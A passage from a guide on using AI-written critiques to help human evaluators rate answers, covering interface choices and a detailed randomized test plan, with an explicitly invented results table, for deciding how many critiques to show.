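The "can't tell" option matters because an evaluator without it may accept a critique that merely sounds plausible. All four choices should take equal effort, and the screen should not preselect one, because people correct an AI less often when doing so takes extra effort.

Evaluators should enter the rating themselves, rather than have the interface calculate it from their choices. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* describes a small trial in which an AI read four human reviews of a paper and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The list of flaws an evaluator accepts may likewise be a poor guide to their overall opinion.

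There is no direct evidence that buttons make ratings more accurate. They might encourage evaluators to consider each critique separately, or lead them to click out of habit instead of reading carefully. Measuring how long evaluators spend on each critique would help show which is happening.

### A test for a labeling team

A labeling team needs to know how many critiques to show from the top of its own critic's ranked list. Critiques lower in the list are usually worse, so a test of list length, unlike the direct test of filtering, should let longer lists contain a larger share of false critiques. The following plan would suit a team of 80 evaluators who ordinarily see about 30 flawed answers in every 100.

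1. **Prepare the answers.** Experts assemble 120 test answers, 36 with a planted flaw and 84 without. Two experts check each answer without seeing any critiques. They should check carefully, because when Agarwal and colleagues audited 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, they blamed 12 on a wrong or ambiguous answer key.
2. **Prepare the critiques.** The critic writes up to eight critiques of each answer and ranks them. Experts mark each critique as valid, minor or false. The team also plants false critiques that the critic has written in the past, at random places in the lists. It removes all the critiques from nine of the flawed answers, to test whether evaluators trust the critic's silence.
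3. **Measure unaided performance.** For one week, everyone works without critiques, and their ordinary work includes 20 other test answers. This shows who is already accurate and who is already strict.
4. **Assign the groups at random.** Twenty evaluators continue without critiques, while groups of 20 see up to one, four or eight. Each group should contain a similar mix of strong and weak evaluators. They stay in the same group for four weeks, so that any fatigue has time to develop.
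5. **Mix in the test answers.** Each evaluator rates three test answers a day, 60 in total. Evaluators know that their work includes tests, but not which answers they are.

The group without critiques has to work during the same four weeks as the others. Unaided raters in the DeepMind study improved by almost seven percentage points between rounds, so a team that only compared results before and after introducing a critic might attribute to the critic an improvement that came from practice.

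The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Critiques shown | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | *d′* | *c* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 77% |
| Up to one | 62% | 14% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 79% |
| Up to four | 74% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Up to eight | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 | 73% |

Evaluators who saw eight critiques caught the most flaws but gave fewer correct verdicts than people with no help, because they became much stricter. Compared with evaluators who saw four critiques, they caught about two more flawed answers in every 100 and rejected about eight more sound ones. Showing eight would be better only if missing a flaw did nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a sound answer.

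The difference in accuracy between showing one critique and showing four is too small for a test of this size to detect reliably. If accuracy typically varies by about eight percentage points between evaluators, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about six points either way. Adjusting for each evaluator's accuracy in the unaided week would narrow that range. If the two designs still looked equal, the team could choose the one that took less time.

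The team should also track the following for each evaluator:

- the shares of flawed and sound answers they reject, which give their discrimination and strictness
- the shares of valid and false critiques they accept
- how often they treat a minor critique as a reason to lower the rating
- how often they identify the planted flaw when they reject a flawed answer
- how many planted flaws they catch when the critic is silent, compared with people who have no critic
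- whether they accept fewer valid critiques in the fourth week than in the first
- how long they take over each answer and each critique.

With 60 test answers, one person's accuracy is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. That is too rough for ranking evaluators, but enough to find someone who accepts or rejects nearly every critique.

Once the team has chosen a length, it can use new test answers to compare other features one at a time, such as quotes versus full explanations. It should repeat the test when it replaces the critic or when its evaluators have noticeably improved. Between tests, it should still send a small random share of ordinary answers to people who see no critiques, because drift in the other ratings would be hard to detect without this comparison.
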